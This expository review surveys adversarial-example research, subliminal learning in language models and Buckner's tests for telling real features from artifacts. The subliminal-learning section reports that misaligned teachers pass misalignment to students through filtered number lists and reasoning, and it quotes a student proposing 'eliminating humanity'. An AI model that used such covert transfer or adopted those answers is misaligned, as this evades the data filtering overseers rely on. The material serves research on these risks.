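
### The 2019 exchange in Distill

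The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published their comments with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first, but each reproduced the mislabeled-image experiment with his own code.

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh found a weakness in the version with random labels. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1. The feature is initially uncorrelated with the random labels, but each perturbation moves it slightly towards the new label, creating a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on robust features alone. Its accuracy on normal test images was 23.5% when trained on the random-label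 set, but only 6.8%, below chance, when trained on the shifted-label set. The 63.3% figure therefore overstates what non-robust features can do, while the 43.7% figure remains valid.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also be plain defects. He searched for perturbations that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but caused a newly trained network to give the same wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for standard perturbations. When he repeated the mislabeled-image experiment with them, the new network got 2.8% of normal images right and gave the shifted label 70.8% of the time, because the perturbations contained nothing useful to learn. He allowed perturbations up to size 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used, so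 his percentages are not directly comparable with theirs.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data has no brittle pattern. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple rule classifies the images correctly even after very large perturbations. A network trained until it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost every test image when each pixel moved by 0.01. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorized the wrong labels, the network was robust.

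Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing defects in models will not remove the problem. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, because other networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not fool them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that rely on features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing features.

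Another commenter, Eric Wallace, got a similar effect without adversarial perturbation. He trained a new network on images that an earlier network had misclassified, keeping the wrong labels, and the new network did better than chance on the real test set. This suggests that the mislabeled images carry information about what the first network had learned. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but saw no conflict. If a network labels a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, the next network can learn from that label that frogs tend to appear against green, which helps it classify real photographs.

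The critics did more damage to the formal definition. Nakkiran argued that it is empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real data and differs only elsewhere. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by this definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh made a related point with linear features, f(x) = a·x, scaled to have variance one. For these, usefulness under attack is

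E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖ / s

where ‖a‖ is the length of the weight vector and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. A feature is thus brittle if it has large weights on directions in which images hardly vary. Goh broke CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs down into such directions and found none that was both useful and brittle by itself.

He could construct such features in two ways. The first added up many weak, brittle directions into a useful, brittle feature, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The second mixed a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one. This mixture also satisfied the definition, but its brittle part predicts nothing, so the label "useful non-robust feature" is misleading. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this. Their shifted-label experiment is better evidence than the definition because it excludes such mixtures.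 An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn the wrong label from the robust part.

Nakkiran also pointed out that an attacker could perturb only the training images and leave every label correct. Because the class labels are interchangeable, a network trained on these images would, going by the original figures, give one particular wrong answer 43.7% of the time, such as "bird" for cats. Someone inspecting the training set would find nothing wrong with it.

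### Small parts of visible things

A perturbation that looks like noise may be related to objects that people recognize. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to separate statistical quirks of the dataset.

To test this, they trained networks on mislabeled images in which only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images rebuilt from a robust model, in which only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should score at chance or, after training with shifted labels, below it. On the nine-class set, where chance is 11%, networks trained with shifted labels scored between 22% and 24%. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored only 11% to 14%. Some non-robust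 features seem to be linked to robust ones, but these results do not show how many.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that non-robust features also occur in medical scans, and that they generally look like noise when isolated. They can cause mistakes even without an adversarial attack, because a feature that agrees with the label on average can still indicate the wrong label for a particular image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unmodified test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and traces the standard models' errors to non-robust features.

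### Little use without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubted that predicting labels is enough to make a feature real. A meaningless mark can predict a label perfectly if someone puts it on every picture of one class and on no others. They proposed that a truly useful feature should also help models that learn in ways other than predicting labels.

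Researchers later made two versions of CIFAR-10, one using a robust model and one using an ordinary model, as in the 2019 experiment. They trained networks on each version by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three were self-supervised: matching altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise (diffusion). They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images. Each kind of feature was scored by its worst result across the four methods. Robust features scored 0.79 and non-robust features 0.31. Guessing among ten classes would score about 0.11 if normal accuracy were 90%, so little of the non-robust features' usefulness remained.

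Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

This test is hard for faint features, though. In the set rebuilt from the ordinary model, most of what is visible in each picture comes from a random photograph unrelated to the label. A network filling in missing patches reduces its error much more by modeling that photograph than by modeling the faint pattern on top of it. The faint pattern is worth learning only when the network is trained on labels. The result therefore shows that these features are not general-purpose descriptions of images, but it does not contradict the finding that they predict the labels of new photographs.

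Li and colleagues also attacked networks trained on the robust version of the data, using AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than the one from 2019. With the original kind of limit and ε = 0.5, a network trained with labels kept 18.9% accuracy, close to the original 21.9%. When the limit instead capped the change to each number at 4/255, one such network kept 12.4%. A network that had learned from the robust images by the contrastive method kept only 0.2%. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore gives networks trained with labels some protection against attacks under the original kind of limit, but gives little protection otherwise.

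### Interference between stored features

A feature might also be brittle because of how a network stores it. A representation of n numbers has room for n directions at right angles to one another. If each feature has its own such direction, the network can read each one without interference from the others. Networks often store more than n features, so some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. For example, the image network ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a representation of 512 numbers.

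If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction scaled to length one, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

Interference is the total amount that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. On normal inputs most features are inactive, so interference stays small, and the network can learn to ignore small readings. An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "frog" and the attacker raises each by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the reading for "frog", but together they add 0.5.

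Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 input numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely active, because the features then seldom clash. As they made the features rarer, superposition generally increased, and so did the damage from attacks. When they instead used adversarial training to make the networks more resistant to attacks, superposition decreased.

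Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in real networks or change it at will. As a proxy, Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's representations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the representations of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that the robust networks have less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-18, normal images activated about 126 features on average, and images altered by a strong attack activated about 351.

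This evidence is indirect, and another measurement conflicts with it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition in real networks. Its findings contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, which predicts that adversarial training should reduce superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make more exact predictions. They trained small linear networks to say which of k classes had the most evidence in the input, after squeezing that input through a layer of m numbers. If W is the matrix that maps the input to that layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network reads for the original and target classes, the most effective perturbation is proportional to

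Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The perturbations that attacks found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores and holds for any linear network, with or without overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

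A comparison between layer sizes is more convincing. Attacks succeeded when the layer had fewer numbers than there were classes. When it had as many numbers as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

The toy-network results may also explain why attacks carry over from one network to another. Networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently when the inputs were unrelated to each other, and only 5% of attacks carried over. With strong correlations in the data, the networks were forced into nearly the same arrangement each time, and 98% of attacks carried over.

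Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common type of image network. When an attack made one of these networks mistake a truck for a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Overlap between classes therefore explains little about attacks on networks with enough dimensions to represent each class separately, although features in earlier layers may still overlap. The team concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

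### Whether the two explanations fit together

According to the 2019 account, brittleness is a property of patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues hold that it depends on how a network stores features, so the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition, in which a network's stored features overlap, could also explain the mislabeled-image experiment, because the perturbations would activate overlapping features that are useful in themselves.

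Elimadi (2026) connects the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces the overlap. He used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong to represent robust ones and 70 weak to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while ordinary training dropped no features at two of them.

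The design makes this outcome likely. The weak features are 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so losing one adds only about 1/900 as much squared error. The attacks typically had a size of around 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The network also only reconstructs its input, so the weak features have no label to predict. They are therefore non-robust but not useful in the 2019 sense. Elimadi's chain is plausible, but he has shown it only in toy networks, and the contrary measurements in real networks are a reason not to assume it holds there.

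The simple cases suggest that either cause can make a classifier vulnerable without the other. In the example with two measurements, the classifier is vulnerable even though nothing overlaps. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, the inputs contain no especially faint pattern, and overlap alone creates the vulnerability. A real network can have both problems, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes.

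### What survives of the 2019 claim

The evidence still supports the central finding that networks trained on labeled photographs pick up signals people do not notice, and that those signals help classify new photographs. The shifted-label experiment is the best evidence because independent researchers reproduced it and neither leakage from visible features nor overfitting explains its results.

The slogan that adversarial examples are features and not bugs is too strong, as Ilyas and colleagues accepted within months. The term "non-robust" probably doesn't describe the data alone, because whether a pattern is useful depends partly on the training method, and whether it is brittle may depend on how a network stores it. The experiments also don't establish what the patterns are. Some seem to be fragments of visible objects, and others may be artifacts, as Buckner has argued.

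Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its reasoning can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If Springer and colleagues are right about noses and whiskers, people could understand some of these features once they knew where to look. When a model uses the others, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails leaves out part of what it used. A model would have to be trained differently to ignore those features.

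## Traits passed on through data that looks meaningless

The networks that learned from mislabeled photographs could start from scratch because the faint signals they picked up also occur in real photographs. A language model trained on data that looks meaningless to people can instead pick up traits of the model that wrote the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this effect subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, they report that a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and that a second model trained on those lists also came to favor owls.

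This transfer of traits arises in distillation, where developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. They often filter the teacher's outputs first to keep unwanted content out of the student.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, either by describing the trait in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. This model, the teacher, continued short lists of numbers, and the team discarded every answer that broke a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the teacher's prompt, and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

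Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 student trained on thousands of number lists from a GPT-4.1 teacher mentioned the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. To check whether training on number lists alone could cause this, the team also trained a student on numbers from a teacher with no favorite. That student gave the same answers only 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

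The team looked for traces of the trait in the data. They read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify them. They also tried in-context learning, in which a model sees examples in its prompt but does not train on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

### Harmful answers from filtered data

The same procedure can pass on misalignment, here meaning a broad tendency to give harmful or malicious answers. Scientific American reports that researchers had a misaligned teacher write number lists, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A student trained on the filtered lists still became more likely to give harmful answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed "eliminating humanity", according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

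In a more realistic test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on it became misaligned anyway, while students of aligned teachers did not. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a misaligned-response rate of 29.55% in a later experiment with number lists.

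Not every trait transfers, and some transfer imprecisely. In comments under their post on *Subliminal Learning*, the team reported that they could not transmit wealth-seeking behavior, and that a student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher might also come to like other birds more. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) maps such side effects among 30 traits and finds similar clusters of traits across models. Abilities can transfer too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights.

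### The need for a shared starting model

Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The team's April 2026 Nature article, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describes the condition for transfer as the teacher and student having the same "or behaviourally matched" base models.

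This is also the best evidence that the filters had not missed some hint about owls, because a readable hint should have worked on Qwen2.5 as well.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student models start with the same parameters, one small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever inputs are used. Zhang and Chen (2026) summarize the core of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

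Let Δ be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's adjustable numbers. For a given input, let J be the table that shows how much each output changes when each adjustable number changes slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's numbers by

η JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this change agrees with the teacher's, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

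Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The student's step therefore either goes partly in the direction of the teacher's change or is perpendicular to it.

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂. Training raised the teacher's a by 0.3 and lowered its b by 0.1. On the input (1, 2), the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. Imitation changes the student's a and b in proportion to 0.1 and 0.2. This moves b the wrong way, but the overlap with the teacher's changes is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, the square of the difference in output. On the input (1, 3), the teacher's two changes cancel, so the student learns nothing.

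The inputs enter only through J. They affect how much of the teacher's change shows up in its outputs, but they cannot make the overlap negative, and they can be unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the teacher's change was a single small training step on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student worse at that task.

A student with a different starting point has a different table, J′, and its outputs may differ from the teacher's for other reasons. The overlap is then a product of two different quantities, so it can be negative.

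The theorem does not fully explain the owl experiment. It covers only one training step, and it assumes that the teacher's adjustable numbers have changed, but a teacher that only has a prompt about owls has the same numbers as the student.

### Learning digits from noise

A small experiment comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognize handwritten digits using ten outputs, one for each digit, and gave it a few extra outputs that did not affect its training. A student network with the same initial weights then learned to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student could then classify digits without having seen a digit or a label.

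Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, with three extra outputs and 100 different starting points. The students classified 55% of digits correctly on average, where guessing gives 10%, and individual results ranged from 26% to 76%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's imitation training with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two directions agreed in 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed this small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%. The students still matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well, so the shared component had taught them about digits.

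Noise works better than real images. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of squared expression and suggests that this is because noise varies in every direction, so it exposes more of the teacher's change than structured images do. The number of extra outputs also limits how much can be passed on.

The overlap cannot be negative, but it can be close to zero. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher that recognized digits correctly but confused trousers with sandals, then trained students to imitate only its digit outputs on pictures of digits. A small fully connected student confused trousers with sandals 41% as often as the teacher did. Small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, picked up almost none of the confusion. Zhang and Chen also found that transfer weakens when the teacher moves too far from the starting point, because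 the approximation behind the theorem is no longer accurate.

### How numbers can carry a preference

A prompt about owls slightly changes the probability that a model assigns to every number it might write. Liu and colleagues measure this with a preference gap, which is a list's log-probability under the trait prompt minus its average log-probability under neutral prompts. They prove that the average gap over lists the teacher writes under the trait prompt is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the prompt changes the probabilities.

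Suppose the log-probability of a list is, on average, 0.01 bits higher under the owl prompt than under a neutral one. Across 10,000 independent lists, the difference adds up to about 100 bits, which makes the whole dataset around 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable under the owl prompt. Any single list gives almost no evidence of which prompt was used, like each of the weak cues that a classifier adds up.

Liu and colleagues found that a list's gap only weakly predicted the effect of one training step on that list, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated with the student's movement towards the trait at 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging within groups tends to raise correlations, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but the small effects accumulate in the expected direction.

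*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why changing the probabilities of numbers would affect answers about owls. Some tokens may be entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. The paper attributes this to a kind of superposition, since a model has far more tokens than internal dimensions. In one Qwen2.5 model, "owl" was entangled with "087" and "cat" with "23". Telling the model that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it named the cat as its favorite animal from 1% to 90%.

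Zur and colleagues also found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers appeared unusually often in lists from teachers that favored that animal. When they prevented a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from choosing low-probability tokens, transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens account for only part of the effect. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean several things, such as the two becoming likely together or the model representing them in similar directions. Evidence for one kind of link does not establish the other.

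Another 2025 study, by Schrodi and colleagues, is evidence against entanglement as the main explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer persisted when Schrodi's team left entangled tokens out of the training data. The team traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly removed the transfer.

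Blank and colleagues explain how a student could learn a trait that the teacher has only because of a prompt. They averaged the difference that the trait prompt made to the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes internally. This gave a steering vector, a fixed list of amounts to add to a model's activations. When they added the vector to a model with no trait prompt, its number lists passed on the trait, and when they kept the prompt but removed the vector, transfer nearly disappeared. Students developed a closely aligned vector of their own, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of their acquired preference. On this account, the vector affects both what the model says about animals and which numbers it picks, so a student that learns the vector from the numbers also changes its answers about animals.

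The vector also seemed to predict which traits would transfer. Of 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5, four had vectors that could not make the model prefer them, and none of the four transferred. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later showed that two of them, frogs and rabbits, could transfer strongly to the same model with different training settings. A trait can therefore pass to a student even if its vector fails this test.

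### How much depends on the training

Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the effect. But a teacher model's own paraphrases can carry a trait. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gisler and colleagues in which animal preferences passed through paraphrases that had been checked for accuracy, even when the content opposed the preference.

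Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that how often a student model shows the trait also depends on the surrounding text. They trained a Qwen2.5 student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default opening instruction throughout training. At one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction and 12.9% when tested with no instruction. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

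Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it. A setting called the rank determines the size of the addition. They found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

Feng and colleagues trace the first result to using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When they chose the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 lists, so transfer doesn't require LoRA but needs far more data without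 it.

These figures come from the learning rates that gave the most transfer. Feng and colleagues also used a more usual criterion, choosing the rate at which students best predicted new number lists. Owl and dog preferences then transferred little at any rank, but cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks. It is therefore harder to judge how often the effect occurs in ordinary training than whether it can occur.

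### Transfer between different models

Later experiments weaken the claim that teacher and student must share a starting model. Feng and colleagues trained students on a million number lists from a Qwen2.5 teacher that favored cats. A student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen2.5 student did so in 57% to 80% of its answers. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between models than within one.

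Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose, but the prose may contain hints that people could read. Feng and colleagues examined a dataset from a teacher model with a preference for Catholicism, which an AI judge had filtered to remove references to the religion. About one entry in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different judge rejected about half of the sampled entries with such words and only 2% of the others.

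*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues that doesn't require the teacher to write anything. They scored existing examples of preferred and rejected answers by how well the examples agreed with a teacher's trait prompt, then trained students on the best matches. Some of these selections worked on different models. Models trained on similar text may share some associations, so part of the signal could carry over between model families.

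### A pattern that depends on who reads it

The owl numbers contain a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, because some numbers occur more often than they would without the prompt, and anyone could count them. But 087 is connected to owls only within a particular model. Zur and colleagues knew which numbers to count because they had first looked at the model's probabilities.

An observer who has the starting model can compare how probable the lists are under different animal prompts, and may learn a good deal about the teacher's favorite animal. For a person or a model from another family, the lists contain almost no usable information about it. Reading the lists more carefully would not help them much, because they lack the starting model. So inspecting such data without the model that produced it cannot rule out a hidden trait.

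A patient's sex affects the retina independently of any network, so separately trained networks can detect it and ophthalmologists can learn to see some of the differences. The owl numbers, by contrast, are evidence only about the model that generated them. They resemble a writer's habits of style, except that people can notice those habits, while only a model similar to the one that generated the numbers can pick up the trait.

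The boundary is not sharp, since a Llama student learned a little from numbers that Qwen generated. People can also use a model to reveal patterns they cannot read themselves. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites researchers who recovered a teacher's trait from its data by optimizing a prompt, which put the pattern into readable words.

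## Telling a real feature from a shortcut or an artifact

When a network learns a feature that nobody knew about, it is often unclear whether the feature is evidence about the world, like the signs of sex in the retina, or about a model, like the owl numbers. Buckner argues that neither the feature's predictive success nor people's inability to see it can show which it is, and he proposes three tests that might.

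### Buckner's argument

Goodman's "grue" means green before some date, say 2040, and blue from then on. If every emerald examined so far has been green, every one has also been grue. These observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", even though the first implies that emeralds will be blue in 2041.

Goodman called a predicate projectible if past cases justify applying it to new ones. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" does not, but he could not find a difference that explained why. The definition of "grue" includes a date, but only if one starts with the words "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2040 and green from then on) would have to define green as grue before 2040 and bleen from then on. The only advantage he found for "green" was its long use, which might be an accident of history.

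The same problem arises with a trained network. Many rules fit its training data equally well but give different predictions for new cases, and a good score on past data cannot show which rules will continue to hold.

The philosopher W. V. Quine replied to Goodman in 1969 that our preference for "green" has an evolutionary origin. Some similarities stand out to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. That gives us some practical reason to trust our sense of similarity, but it does not show that other predicates would fail. Quine expected mature sciences to abandon everyday similarity and use whatever predicates their best theories needed.

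Buckner then suggests that neural networks may have found projectible predicates that evolution did not prepare people to notice. He cites the finding that non-robust features help to classify new photographs. His example from science is AlphaFold, a network that beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first protein-folding competition. Its success may depend on complex "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain, which people cannot readily grasp. Buckner says the comparison with non-robust features is speculative, but his argument requires only that it could be correct.

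Predictive success is not enough to establish that a feature is a real property of the thing under study, because artifacts can be predictive too. A lens flare in a photograph predicts the position and brightness of the light source, but the lens produced the flare, and nothing of that shape was in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him visual migraines. He had them nowhere else in the country, so the jagged arc in his vision was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

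The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. A square wave that jumps from −1 to 1 can be approximated by adding N sine waves:

S_N(x) = (4/π) · [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2N − 1)x)/(2N − 1)]

Just after the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 before settling near 1. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump, to a distance of π/(2N), but never brings its height below about 1.18. The peak is an excellent guide to where the jump is, but it overstates the height of the wave by about 18%.

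Dismissing a feature because people cannot perceive it would be just as wrong. Many animals, including some birds, have four types of color receptor, while most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to us can have striking contrasts for such a bird, and a mating display may depend on them. These contrasts come from the light the feathers reflect, so they are as real as the colors people see.

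### Signal, noise, shortcut and artifact

Signal is a predictive pattern that comes from the thing being studied. Noise is variation that carries no information about the target, so memorizing it does not help a model predict new cases. An artifact is a predictive pattern produced by the way the data were measured or processed. A shortcut is a cue that predicts well on the available data but is not what the task was meant to measure, and it fails when conditions change.

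*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* gives the example of a text label added to a scan. A network that relies on the label scores well on scans that have one and badly on others. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) mentions networks that use chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a network that relies on drains will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

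"Artifact" describes where a feature comes from, and "shortcut" describes how a model uses it. A chest drain is a real object in the patient's chest, so it can be a shortcut without being an artifact. The Gibbs overshoot is an artifact, but someone who only wants to locate the jump can use it safely.

Buckner notes that the usual definition of an artifact, an unwanted product of the method, depends on what people want. J. J. Abrams put lens flares in a *Star Trek* film on purpose, and one fan counted 721 of them. Defining artifacts by their origin avoids part of this problem, because a flare comes from the lens whether or not the director wants it. But someone still has to decide what is being studied, since an engineer testing the lens would treat the flare as signal.

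### Three tests

A feature can sometimes be traced to the design choice that produces it. Early image-generating networks, for instance, left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Engineers traced these to the step size the networks used when enlarging an image, and a different enlargement method reduced them. Buckner wants a catalog of the features that classifiers use, listing the design choices that tend to produce each kind.

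One test, borrowed from sociology, where no single survey method is fully reliable, is whether different methods agree. If several unlike methods find the same feature, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them. But it is hard to know what to vary. Non-robust image features mostly pass the test when researchers change the network's design, but mostly fail it when they change the training method from labels to self-supervision. Agreement also can't rule out causes that the methods share. For example, ten different networks trained on the same photographs would all find the same lens flares.

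Methods can also agree because they share a fault. Cajas and colleagues collected more than 20 ways of detecting shortcuts in a model's representations and tried 12 of them on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms, but since those three always report a shortcut, this amounts to requiring four of the other nine. On one set of chest X-rays, five of 13 methods detected information about race. Excluding the three unreliable methods leaves two of ten.

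Intervention means changing the feature to see whether anything else changes with it. Medication could have stopped Buckner's migraines, but it would not have changed the forest. But if adjusting an interaction fingerprint made a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is real.

Buckner accepts that this may be too strict a requirement. A fever, for example, is a real sign of infection even though cooling the patient does not cure the infection. When a sign is an effect, it is more informative to change the supposed cause, in this case by treating the infection and seeing whether the fever goes. Researchers can also alter an image and see whether a model's answer changes, which shows what the model relies on but not whether the cue came from the patient or the imaging machine.

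### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social, political and legal category, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Radiologists widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan.

The main data were about 680,000 chest X-rays of some 209,000 patients, from three collections called MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory. The team also used smaller sets of other scans. The networks classified chest X-ray patients as Asian, Black or White, and most of the others as Black or White. The AUCs were high even when the test images came from a collection that the network had not seen in training:

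| Type of image | Tested on the same collection | Tested on another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

A network in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* later reached 0.95 on other data, so the figure for mammograms is not an upper limit.

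Gichoya and colleagues then looked for ordinary explanations. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55. The patients' recorded diseases reached at most 0.61, and breast density and age together reached 0.61. A model that used age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, so the team also clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, which mostly show bone. The networks still predicted race with AUCs of about 0.95.

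None of these factors can be the main cause by itself. But a network can combine many weak cues, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that these and other features together might explain part of the result.

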